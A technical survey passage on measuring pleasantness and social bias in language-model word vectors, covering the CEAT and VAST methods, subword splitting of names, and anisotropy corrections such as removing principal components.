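*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a survey by Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), lists more options, including a version of the test that takes its vectors from the first four layers of BERT. They found that results depend heavily on the tester's choice of vector, templates and word lists.

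### Averaging over many sentences

A tester can also collect many natural sentences that contain a word and average the word's vectors across them. Bommasani and colleagues found that these averages matched four sets of human similarity ratings substantially better than vectors produced by feeding the model the word alone, and that using more sentences helped. With the smaller BERT, increasing the total number of sentences for about 2,000 words from 10,000 to a million raised the best correlation on SimLex-999 from .46 to .51 and on a similar test for verbs from .30 to .39.

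The layer whose vectors best matched human ratings also changed with the number of sentences averaged. It was layer 1 on all four tests with 10,000 sentences, but layer 3 on SimLex-999 and layer 4 on the verbs with a million. Vectors in the later layers vary more from sentence to sentence, and averaging cancels some of that variation. A claim that a certain layer holds word meaning therefore depends partly on how many sentences the researcher used.

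Newer and much larger models behave similarly. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested ten models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, on 58 word properties, such as valence, concreteness and frequency. They extracted each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the template "What is the meaning of the word WORD?", and from an average over 50 natural sentences. They then trained a linear regression on each layer to predict the human ratings, and subtracted the score it reached with shuffled ratings.

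Putting the word in a sentence improved the prediction of all 58 properties, with a median gain of .11 in the share of variance explained. Averaging over 50 sentences worked slightly better than using the single template. The choice among the three methods changed the results about as much as the choice of model. Tikhomirova and Wulff still consider the template good enough for large studies, since it needs one sentence per word rather than 50.

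Their regression can use any direction in the space, whereas a WEAT relies on cosine similarity, so these results show what information the vectors hold, not what a WEAT would measure. A poor score for words alone does not mean that their vectors hold no valence information, since *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reported a correlation of .71 for words without any surrounding sentence.

Averaging a word's vectors across sentences has two drawbacks for measuring bias. First, the result still depends on the bias formula. When Bommasani and colleagues applied several published formulas to the same averaged BERT vectors, one showed gender bias rising to a peak just below the top layer, another showed it highest near both ends of the model, and a third showed it barely changing across layers. Second, an average hides variation between sentences. A name with pleasant associations in half of its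 sentences and unpleasant ones in the other half may look neutral.

### Sampling the sentences: CEAT

Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) keeps the variation that comes from the surrounding sentence. They collected sentences containing the WEAT words from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014, and ran them through ELMo, BERT, GPT and the smallest GPT-2. For each word, they picked one of its vectors at random, then calculated the WEAT effect size from these vectors. They repeated this 10,000 times for each test to get a distribution of effect sizes.

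To summarise the distribution, they borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining separate studies. Such a model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Here each random draw of sentences plays the part of a study. The combined effect size (CES) is a weighted average of the individual effect sizes $d_i$:

$$\mathrm{CES}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

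*N* is the number of draws, $V_i$ is the variance within draw *i*, and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between draws. Guo and Caliskan estimate the variance between draws with $W_i=1/V_i$ and

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\frac{Q-(N-1)}{c},\qquad Q=\sum W_i d_i^2-\frac{\left(\sum W_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum W_i},\qquad c=\sum W_i-\frac{\sum W_i^2}{\sum W_i}$$

and set it to zero if *Q* is less than *N* − 1. The standard error of the combined effect is $1/\sqrt{\sum v_i}$, and the *p*-value is two-sided, so CEAT can detect effects against the stereotype.

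If the variance within draws is about the same every time, all the weights are equal and the combined effect is the ordinary mean of the 10,000 effect sizes. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*N*, which is 100 here. If the effect sizes had a standard deviation of .5, the standard error would be .005, and a mean effect of .02 would have a *p*-value below .0001.

This explains why nearly every CEAT result is significant, many with *p*-values below 10⁻³⁰. A tiny *p*-value only shows that the mean for these words, over these sentences, is not exactly zero. It doesn't show that other names would give the same answer, because all 10,000 draws use the same names. The effect sizes and their spread are the useful part of CEAT. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, five of their tests lost significance, but no effect size changed by as much as .1.

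The combined effects for the six pleasantness tests, with randomly drawn sentences, were as follows.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European-American, African-American names (test 3) | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| The same comparison (test 4) | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
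| The same comparison (test 5) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| Young people's, old people's names | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.07 | −0.16 |

Guo and Caliskan also found that effect sizes varied most in GPT-2, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo. The difference between models was especially clear in a test that compared Mexican-American women's names with European-American men's, using words stereotypically linked to each group. The combined effect was 1.51 in ELMo and −.32 in GPT-2. When effect sizes vary widely, the average can match the stereotype even though many individual results go against it. If effect sizes followed a bell curve with a mean of .2 and a standard deviation of .5, for example, about a third would be negative. An earlier study that used a single set of sentences could have found an effect anywhere in such a distribution, and Guo and Caliskan found that the effects in Tan and Celis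 were individual samples from the distributions that Guo and Caliskan measured.

Guo and Caliskan, who developed CEAT, conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased of the four models they tested. The control tests give good reason to doubt this, since GPT-2's vectors placed weapons closer to the pleasant words than musical instruments were. A measurement that gets weapons wrong is weak evidence about people's names. Wolfe and Caliskan checked GPT-2 more directly with VAST, and their results support the doubt. In random Reddit sentences, the model's top layer, which CEAT used, has a VAST score of only .17, so the effect sizes account for about 3% of the variation in human ratings. A geometric correction removes much of this weakness. The low race effects in the original GPT are more interesting, because that model passed both control tests with effects above 1.

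CEAT's results depend on the sentences used, even with 10,000 draws. Guo and Caliskan reran every test with the same set of sentences for all four models. They describe the differences as low, but in BERT the association of men's names with careers fell from .92 to .41, and in GPT-2 the first race test went from −.19 to .09. They also acknowledge that Reddit comments reflect their writers' biases. If those writers mention some names mostly in hostile comments, the hostile wording can affect the names' vectors, and CEAT cannot separate that effect from what the model had already learned about the names.

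### VAST's four kinds of sentence

VAST takes words that people have already rated for pleasantness and tests them in four sentence settings. In the random setting, each word appears in one randomly chosen Reddit sentence. In the bleached setting, every word goes into "This is WORD", the same template that SEAT used. The aligned and misaligned settings both use "It is … to think of WORD", and the words that fill the gap depend on the human rating of WORD, on a scale from 1 to 9.

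| Human rating | Gap in the aligned setting | Gap in the misaligned setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00–2.49 | very unpleasant | very pleasant |
| 2.50–3.99 | unpleasant | pleasant |
| 4.00–5.99 | neither pleasant nor unpleasant | (unchanged) |
| 6.00–7.49 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 7.50–9.00 | very pleasant | very unpleasant |

WORD comes last in every template. This matters for GPT-2, where a word's vector can draw only on the words before it. If "kitten" came first, GPT-2 would form its vector before processing "pleasant", so the vector would be the same in the aligned and misaligned settings. In the random setting, a word may well come near the start of its sentence, where GPT-2 has little context to use.

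The polar words keep their aligned sentences even in the misaligned setting, so "kitten" has the same surrounding sentence as "vomit". If the vector for "kitten" incorporates much of its context, it moves towards the vectors for the unpleasant polar words and the VAST score falls.

Wolfe and Caliskan found that GPT-2's scores for the bleached, random and misaligned settings are within .01 of one another at layer 8 for all three lexica, then separate in higher layers. At layer 11, with the Bellezza lexicon, the scores are .77 for the aligned setting, .76 for bleached, .72 for random and .55 for misaligned. All four drop sharply at layer 12, the top layer.

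They reason that if the scores agree between settings, the vector carries the word's own meaning, because a clashing sentence hasn't changed the score. If the scores differ, the vector also reflects the context. On this reading, GPT-2's vectors represent the word itself best at layer 8 and then take on more of the sentence as the model prepares to predict what comes next. The misaligned score at layer 11 is still .55, well above zero, even though most words appear in sentences that contradict their ratings, so the word still matters at that layer.

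The random setting's score of .72 is useful for bias research. It is only .04 below the bleached score, so natural sentences do not obscure the pleasantness of ordinary words by much at that layer. Wolfe and Caliskan got broadly similar scores when they repeated the random setting with other sentences.

Other models follow different patterns, so a layer that suits one model is a poor guide to which layer suits another. In XLNet, a 2019 model that Wolfe and Caliskan group with GPT-2, the settings are closest at layer 4 and furthest apart at layer 11 of 12. In RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer training on more text, they differ from the first layer onward. GPT-2 also mixes in other words from its first layer, so the difference between it and RoBERTa can't be explained simply by when context becomes available. It probably has more to do with training, as RoBERTa learns to recover hidden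 words from their surroundings, while GPT-2 learns to predict the next word.

### How far agreement between settings can be trusted

Two settings can have the same VAST score but produce different vectors, and even different effect sizes for the same words. Two sets of effect sizes that each correlate at .80 with the human ratings could contain quite different errors and correlate with each other at as little as .28. Comparing the effect sizes from two settings directly, word by word, would be a stronger test.

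Still, the agreement at layer 8 is hard to dismiss, because the misaligned setting pushes words in a known direction. If context had much influence on measured pleasantness, the misaligned score should be lower than the bleached one. The agreement is compatible with Ethayarajh's finding that one fixed vector explains little of a word's variation, because a sentence can change most of a word's vector and still leave the word on the same side of the pleasantness scale.

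The separation at layer 11 is harder to interpret, because the misaligned score may fall for reasons unrelated to pleasantness. In that setting, "kitten" and "vomit" appear in the same template, and vectors from otherwise identical sentences may resemble each other regardless of what the sentences mean. A control could use two neutral templates, such as "On Monday we talked about WORD" for pleasant words and "On Friday we talked about WORD" for unpleasant ones, and then swap them for the words being scored but not for the polar words. If the score fell by as much as before, the cause would be the shared wording and not its pleasantness.

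### The aligned setting and the comparison with static embeddings

The aligned setting has a more basic weakness, because its templates contain part of the answer. The experimenter chooses "pleasant" or "unpleasant" to match a word's human rating, puts that into the sentence, and then checks whether the resulting vector agrees with that same rating.

A model could get a nearly perfect aligned score without encoding anything about what the words mean. Suppose its vectors recorded only the template. Its effect sizes would then take just five values, one for each template. If the human ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 9, and the five effect sizes rose in equal steps, the VAST score would be about .98.

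In practice, GPT-2 gains much less than that from the hint. At layer 11, the aligned score is only .01 above the bleached one, while the misaligned score is .21 below it. One possible reason is that an SC-WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2, so a helpful sentence may push words already near the ends of the scale closer together without improving their order. The gain is larger after the geometric correction, with layer 8 scores of .87 for bleached sentences and .90 for aligned ones. Wolfe and Caliskan take that gap as a sign that context affects the vectors even at the layer where the word's own meaning is clearest.

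Wolfe and Caliskan write that GPT-2 outperforms the best static embeddings, for which Toney-Wails and Caliskan had reported a ValNorm score of .88. This claim relies on GPT-2's aligned score of .90, which was measured with each word in a sentence that indicates how pleasant the word is. Static embeddings are given no such sentence, so the fair comparison is with GPT-2's bleached score, which at .87 is slightly lower than the static one.

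The comparison is closer for GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. At layer 12 of 32, it scored .93 in the aligned setting and .89 in the bleached one. The bleached score is .01 higher than the static embeddings' .88, but that correlation, measured over 399 words, has a 95% confidence interval of about .86 to .90. The comparison also favors the language models because their layer could be chosen. So in 2022 the best contextual vectors were about as good as static ones at ranking ordinary words by pleasantness, which is much better than GPT-2's reputation for poor word vectors would suggest.

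Aligned scores don't help in judging the bias tests either. First names have no valence ratings in these lexica, so anyone writing an aligned sentence for "Jamal" would first have to decide how pleasant the name is, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Wolfe and Caliskan therefore run their bias tests in the bleached setting. But because they use only one sentence per name, they get a single effect size for each test and no measure of how much it would change with a different sentence.

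## Words and names that the model splits into pieces

Names raise a further difficulty, because a language model often has no single vector for a name, even in a fixed sentence. Each model has a limited vocabulary and splits any word outside it into shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary, a process called subword tokenization. GPT-2 uses a method called byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a large body of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Rare words are therefore more likely than common ones to be split.

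BERT keeps "guitar" whole but splits "tomfoolery" into "tom", "fo", "ole" and "ry" (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, 2024). The pieces need not be meaningful, and capitalization can change the split. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, splits "Hawaii" into two pieces but "hawaii" into four (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024).

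In static embeddings such as GloVe, a rare word either has its own vector, perhaps a noisy one, or is missing and has to be left out of the test. A language model always produces vectors for a rare word, even if it represents the word badly, but it produces one for each piece, so the tester has to combine them into a single vector.

### Four ways to represent a split word

VAST tests four ways to get a single vector for a split word: use the first piece's vector, use the last piece's vector, take the mean of all the pieces, or take the maximum, which is the largest value at each position. Suppose a model splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", with the invented vectors (1, 4) and (3, 2). The first piece gives (1, 4), the last gives (3, 2), the mean is (2, 3) and the maximum is (3, 4).

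These choices are not equally good in GPT-2, because each piece's vector depends only on that piece and the text before it. The vector for "Emi" is the same whatever piece follows, and only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole name. Taking the mean or the maximum mixes that vector with vectors based on only part of the word.

### The experiment on split and unsplit words

GPT-2 keeps 8,421 of the 13,915 words in the Warriner lexicon whole and splits the other 5,494. Wolfe and Caliskan randomly selected 5,494 of the unsplit words so that the two sets were the same size, placed each word in a random Reddit sentence, and calculated the VAST score of each set at every layer.

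| Model | Best score, whole words | Best score, split words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | .70 (layer 0) | .46 (layer 8) |
| XLNet | .72 (layer 0) | .45 (layer 5) |

In GPT-2, scores for split words peak at layer 8, where the effect sizes account for only 21% of the variation in ratings, compared with 49% for whole words at layer 0. As expected, representing a split word by its last piece worked better than averaging its pieces.

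For this experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan removed every split word from the two polar lists, then dropped words at random from the longer list until both had 23. Otherwise, a low score might come from badly represented polar words. Garí Soler and colleagues also found that in BERT and three other models, two split words generally have a higher cosine similarity than two whole words, whatever the words mean. If one polar list contained more split words than the other, a split word could therefore lie closer to that list for reasons unrelated to pleasantness.

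Later research on larger models helps explain the slow start. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector for a split word's last piece from inside Llama 2, put it in place of a word in new text, and prompted the model to repeat that word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the full word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the split words, no layer's vector worked. The last piece therefore usually comes to represent the whole word, but for some words it may never do so.

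In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) swapped internal values between runs of the same model to trace how it joins the pieces of a word. In layer 1 of Llama 2 (counting from zero), the attention step, which moves information between positions, carries a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one. The next step in that layer combines this signal with the last piece's own vector. Across twelve models, joining the pieces took one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating vectors, as most recent models do, and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does.

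VAST's peak at layer 8 falls within the slower range. But layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through the small GPT-2, and the twelve models mostly joined the pieces in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. Joining the pieces may therefore only partly explain the late peak.

### Splitting or rarity?

Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that their experiment does not control for word frequency. Tokenizers split words largely because the words are rare, so GPT-2 also had fewer examples from which to learn their meanings. Some of the gap between .70 and .46 might remain even if GPT-2 kept every word whole.

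Garí Soler and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of splitting from that of word frequency. They averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences, then compared the cosine similarities between words with a similarity measure based on WordNet, a database of word meanings. Among nouns with one meaning, the correlation for BERT was .49 for pairs of whole words and .43 for pairs of split words. When they kept only words from a narrow band of frequencies, the correlations were .52 and .44. The gap did not shrink, which suggests that splitting itself lowers the correlation somewhat.

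The control was incomplete, however, because the whole nouns were still typically about four times as common as the split ones in the narrower set, compared with about 160 times in the full set. The damage from splitting also depended on the kind of word, with no significant loss in the narrower set among nouns with several meanings.

In that study, averaging the pieces worked better than taking a weighted average or using the longest piece, but the study did not test using the last piece. BERT uses context on both sides, so every piece can draw on all the others, and averaging loses less information than it would in GPT-2. The best way to combine the pieces may therefore depend on the model.

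Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, applied a stricter method, used by economists, to vocabularies. Byte-pair encoding adds strings of characters to the vocabulary in order and stops at an arbitrary point. Strings just before and just after that cutoff should therefore be alike in frequency and most other respects, except that only the earlier ones are in the vocabulary. Being in the vocabulary made a string about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters, and up to 17 times as probable in small models. Splitting therefore has its own effect on predictions, but these results don't establish how much it changes measured valence.

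A controlled version of the VAST experiment could use the same cutoff, if enough rated words were close to it. A simpler version would match split and whole words on frequency in the training text, length and the spread of their human ratings, since a narrower spread by itself lowers a correlation.

Researchers can also split whole words artificially, as Busigin and Pinter did, which holds both meaning and frequency constant. But the model's training included few or no examples of those splits, so this design could exaggerate the harm from splitting. The result also depends on where the word is split. Llama 2 makes almost the same predictions after "ad" + "vanced" as after "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word.

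### Why names are especially exposed

The names in bias tests differ in these same ways. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5. They used mortgage records and 1990 birth data to label each name with the race and gender of most people who have it, and counted how often the name appears in the models' training texts or in reconstructions of them. The counts below come from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text.

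| Group | Median count per name | Whole in BERT | Whole in GPT-2 | Whole in XLNet | Whole in T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 13,593 | 62% | 54% | 59% | 33% |
| Black men | 12,138 | 56% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| Asian men | 4,172 | 33% | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Hispanic men | 2,215 | 33% | 24% | 34% | 12% |
| White women | 2,142 | 31% | 21% | 26% | 12% |
| Asian women | 1,458 | 22% | 25% | 31% | 20% |
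| Black women | 1,034 | 8% | (see below) | 16% | 3% |
| Hispanic women | 679 | 12% | 9% | 8% | 7% |

The paper reports that GPT-2 keeps 54.1% of Black women's names whole. This is probably a misprint, because it would be the highest figure in its row, and the paper states that every model keeps White men's names whole most often. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether the model keeps it whole ranged from .63 in T5 to .84 in BERT.

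The difference between men's and women's names is often larger than the difference between races. In BERT, White and Black men's names are 6 points apart, while White men's and White women's names are 31 apart. The problem therefore affects tests of gender bias as well as racial bias. Wolfe and Caliskan expect it to extend to other words specific to minority groups, which are also likely to be rare in training text.

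Splitting names could by itself produce a bias result. Suppose a model gives whole names an average association of .05 with pleasantness, regardless of race, and splitting a name lowers this by .03. If 60% of the names in one group are whole and 10% in the other, the group averages are .038 and .023. With added random scatter of .01 among the names, the WEAT effect size is about .86, which is large by the usual convention, even though whole names have the same average association in both groups. If splitting instead added only random noise, it would widen the scatter and make a real bias look smaller.

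Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether models represent rarer names as less pleasant. They put each name into "This person's name is NAME", averaged the vectors of its pieces, and computed its SC-WEAT effect size at the layer that agreed best with human valence ratings. In BERT, frequency and pleasantness had a rank correlation of .49 among names that are not predominantly White, so rarer names tended to lie closer to the unpleasant words.

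That result used the 25-word polar lists. With the eight-word lists, BERT's correlation was −.02. In the other three models, the six correlations ran from −.14 to .23, and most were close to zero. The claim that rare minority names look more unpleasant therefore rests mainly on one model with one pair of lists. Averaging the pieces is a further weakness for GPT-2, where VAST later found that using the last piece works better.

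In BERT, rarity had the opposite effect on a gender stereotype. The more common a woman's name was, the more closely it was associated with family rather than career, with a correlation of −.55 between frequency and association with career. This could be because the model has learned less about rare names, which would weaken all their associations, or because common names appeared in more stereotyped text, but the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

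The study's overfitting explanation has since lost much of its support. Wolfe and Caliskan had found that rare names' vectors vary less from sentence to sentence and change more between the input and later layers. They concluded that the models had fitted these names too closely to the few contexts in which they appeared. Wolfe (2022) then reported, in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, a coding error in the measurement of change between layers. With the error fixed, that change no longer correlated significantly with frequency. The correction does not affect the figures on frequency, splitting and pleasantness.

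### Later studies of names

Splitting does not fully explain the differences between groups. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations, changed only the name, and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled the model. From these error patterns, they could almost always tell Black women's names from White women's, even when BERT kept all the names whole. They could also usually tell whole names from split ones within the same race and gender. The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

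Newer tokenizers still split names unevenly. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tested 12 of these tokenizers on nearly half a million names from Florida voter records. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47% of the White-associated names were kept whole by at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of the Black-associated names. Adjusting for length and frequency reduced the gap but did not remove it. The study measured frequency by the number of voters with each name, which may differ from how often the name appears in training text.

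Nayeem and Rafiei then paired whole names with split names from the same race and gender group, matching them on voter frequency, length and other properties. They measured the probabilities that three recent models assigned to adjectives at an intermediate layer. On average, whole names made words such as "excellent" more probable in a fellowship application, but also words such as "worried" and "ill" in a medical assessment. Split names were therefore not consistently closer to unpleasant words, and no fixed correction to their valence would solve the problem. The differences were large in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, tiny in Llama 3.1 and mixed in Ministral.

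In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers in which a model picked one of two names to complete a sentence. The number of pieces a name was split into had no visible effect on the choice. They drew the names from the 500 most popular for each gender in each of two decades, so the test provides little evidence about rare names. They also judged the effect from a graph and left it out of their statistical model. Splitting may still change internal vectors without changing the final choice, and in Nayeem and Rafiei's models some of the differences shrank or reversed by the output.

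Testing only names that the model leaves whole would remove the difference in splitting, but in BERT it would also exclude 92% of the Black women's names in Wolfe and Caliskan's list. Matching the groups on frequency and number of pieces would keep more of them. The remaining split names would still need a separate check, such as a VAST score at the same layer for ordinary words that are also split.

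## Dominant directions that distort similarity, and ways to correct for them

Cosine similarity can mislead when one number in each vector is much larger than the others, even if the test sentence is suitable and the model keeps the name whole. Suppose two words have the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1), and only the second number reflects pleasantness. The words are opposites in pleasantness, but their cosine is 9,999/10,001, or .9998, because the first number is so much larger than the second. Removing the first number changes the cosine to −1.

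The severity of this problem varies widely among real models. Ono and colleagues drew 2,000 random vectors for each model from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and averaged the cosines between them. If vectors spread evenly in all directions, the average would be close to 0. The actual average was .059 in word2vec and .192 in GloVe, but .821 in BERT's top layer, .954 in RoBERTa's and .997 in GPT-2's. The standard deviation in GPT-2 was only .003, so almost any two words look identical by this measure.

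These averages depend on the sample. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and found average cosine similarities of .885 for GPT-2's top layer, .745 for RoBERTa's and .370 for BERT's. The models rank in the same order as before, but BERT looks far less anisotropic, so figures from different studies can't be used interchangeably.

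### A few dimensions supply most of the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension (each position in the list of numbers), so we can calculate how much each dimension contributes. In GPT-2's top layer, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one of the 768 dimensions accounted for 76% of the average cosine, and three accounted for 97%. In XLNet's top layer, a single dimension accounted for 97%. That dimension's average value was 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. No dimension in word2vec or GloVe accounted for more than about a tenth.

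After they deleted the five dimensions that contributed most to it, the average cosine similarity was at most .25 in every layer of all four language models. They conclude that a handful of "rogue dimensions" produce anisotropy, and that it is not a property of the whole space.

A dimension with large values distorts SC-WEAT mainly when those values vary from word to word. If the value is the same for every word, it pushes all the cosines towards 1 and shrinks the differences between them, but this has little effect on SC-WEAT because an effect size does not depend on how large those differences are.

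Suppose two pleasant words have the vectors (120, 1) and (80, 1), and two unpleasant words have (120, −1) and (80, −1). Subtracting the average vector, (100, 0), leaves (20, 1), (−20, 1), (20, −1) and (−20, −1). The two pleasant words now have a cosine similarity of −.995, while the first pleasant word and the first unpleasant word have a cosine similarity of .995. The vectors no longer all point in nearly the same direction, but the first coordinate still largely determines which words are similar.

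To see how often this happens, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the three dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained 80% of the variation at GPT-2's layer 8, 35% at layer 11 and 23% at the top layer. VAST's bleached score at layer 11 is still .76 without any correction. The likely reason is that the rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to a token's position. VAST's bleached sentence has no full stop and always puts the word in the same place, so these dimensions probably vary much less there than in ordinary text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens that come first in their input have an average cosine above .99 with each other, against .623 for other tokens. Cosine is therefore a poor measure in tests that give GPT-2 single words with no sentence around them, because every unsplit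 word is then in the first position.

### Where anisotropy comes from

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers, the family that includes BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all current language models. One explanation is that rare tokens cause it. A rare token is almost never the right prediction, so training keeps moving its vector in much the same direction, and over time all the vectors acquire a shared offset.

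*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. If rare tokens were the only cause, these models should be much less anisotropic. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and the purely character- or byte-based ones seemed more anisotropic. Speech models were anisotropic in every layer. Image models varied more. Two of the transformers, MiT and ViT, had low average cosines throughout, as did most of the convolutional networks, which are not transformers.

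Godey and colleagues suspect that dominant directions arise from the attention step, which compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from the others. Models often need sharp attention, which concentrates on a few positions. When they added an increasingly large shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention became sharper. They also followed one training run of BERT, in which the average queries and keys drifted along parallel lines as attention sharpened.

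This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. Drift and sharpness rose together in one run of one model, which does not establish that the need for sharp attention caused the drift. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), concluded only that anisotropy "may be an inherent property" of attention. Machina and Mercer argued the opposite in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), citing the large Pythia models, whose vectors spread fairly evenly. These exceptions rule out the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, but all the evidence is compatible with a strong tendency toward anisotropy.

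Training also affects the average. Ono and colleagues measured averages of only .386 and .475 in versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that pushes the vectors of different sentences apart. A tester therefore has to check each model, whichever side is right about the cause.

### Subtracting the mean and removing components

VAST borrows its correction from Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, who designed it for static embeddings. It has two steps, which together make up nullification. The first subtracts the average vector $\vec\mu$ from every vector. The second uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If $\vec u_1,\dots,\vec u_k$ are the first *k* of these directions, each with length 1, the corrected vector is

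$$\vec v\,'=(\vec v-\vec\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\vec u_i\cdot(\vec v-\vec\mu)\big)\,\vec u_i$$

The term in large brackets measures how far the vector extends along direction *i*, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. (In their printed algorithm, this term contains the original vector, not the centred one, which would put part of the average back. The version here follows their description in words.)

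In the four-word example, the first number has a variance of 400 and the second a variance of 1, so the first principal component is the first number. Removing it leaves 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the pleasant words match again.

This procedure reverses the usual practice of discarding the weakest components as noise and keeping the strongest. Mu and Viswanath justified it with two findings from static embeddings. The average vector was between a sixth and half as long as a typical word vector, and the top two components largely tracked word frequency. On seven word-similarity tests with word2vec and GloVe, nullification raised 13 of 14 scores, including GloVe's SimLex-999 score from .41 to .45. The best number of components to remove depended on the vectors and the task, but they suggest removing about one per 100 dimensions, which gives about 8 for GPT-2's 768.

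Wolfe and Caliskan found that 8 of the 768 numbers in a vector from GPT-2's top layer account for more than 80% of its length. Principal component analysis is sensitive to scale, so the top components mostly capture these large numbers. Removing 8 components changed the VAST scores on the Bellezza lexicon.

| Setting | Top layer, before | Top layer, after removing 8 components |
|---|---|---|
| Random | .17 | .58 |
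| Bleached | .32 | .76 |
| Aligned | .42 | .85 |
| Misaligned | .14 | .54 |

In the bleached setting, the correction raises the share of variation in human ratings that the effect sizes explain from 10% to 58%. Much of the valence information was therefore already in the top layer, in a form that cosine similarity could not detect. The corrected bleached and misaligned scores also nearly match the uncorrected scores one layer below, .76 and .55. The random setting recovers less, reaching .58 compared with .72 at layer 11. Natural sentences vary in length, punctuation and word position, and eight components may not capture all the resulting variation.

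The correction also improves vectors that were already good. The layer 8 scores of .87 (bleached) and .90 (aligned) come from removing two components. In XLNet's top layer, removing the first component raises the score from .56 to .74, and removing five raises it to .76, as one would expect if a single dimension dominates the cosine. Wolfe and Caliskan also report improvements in six other model designs, and in seven languages in the multilingual model mT5.

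In contrast, Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing any number of components from GPT-2's top layer did not significantly improve its agreement with human judgements of word similarity. One possible reason is that they averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, while VAST uses one short sentence. The removed components may also differ, since those from ordinary text have to account for full stops and first positions, which hardly matter in a fixed template. A third possible reason is that a similarity score depends on a single cosine, whereas SC-WEAT averages 25 cosines on each side, which cancels some noise. Neither study tested these explanations separately, so the rise from .32 to .76 is good evidence about valence in bleached sentences but does not show that nullification repairs the layer for every purpose.

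### What the removed components carry

Nullification is safe for measuring valence only if the discarded components contain little valence information. Wolfe and Caliskan call these components non-semantic and ran two tests to see what they contain instead.

The first test used the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a set of sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Wolfe and Caliskan took GPT-2's top-layer vector for the last word of each sentence and trained a simple classifier to predict the label. They scored the classifier by weighted F1, which combines how many of its answers are right with how many cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The top 11 components alone reached .65, the same as the full 768-dimensional vector and better than the vector without its top components.

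A score of .65 is modest in absolute terms, because a classifier that labeled every sentence acceptable would score about .58. About 70% of the sentences in the corpus are acceptable.

In the second test, the classifier predicted whether the last word of a sentence was a noun, using either that word's vector or the vector of the word before it. In GPT-2, the earlier vector can only hold a prediction about the last word. The top components of the earlier word always predicted the answer better than those of the last word. Eight components of the earlier word scored .62, against .59 for the same vector with those eight removed. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the components hold information about the sentence that helps GPT-2 predict the next word.

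The tests show that the components carry grammatical information, but a gap of .03 is small, and a classifier can find information in a vector that the model doesn't use. Timkey and van Schijndel tested use directly by setting single dimensions to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions. In the top layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate the cosine had almost no effect. This makes it doubtful that the largest dimensions help predict the next word, though it doesn't strictly contradict Wolfe and Caliskan's finding, because the components they extracted can combine many dimensions.

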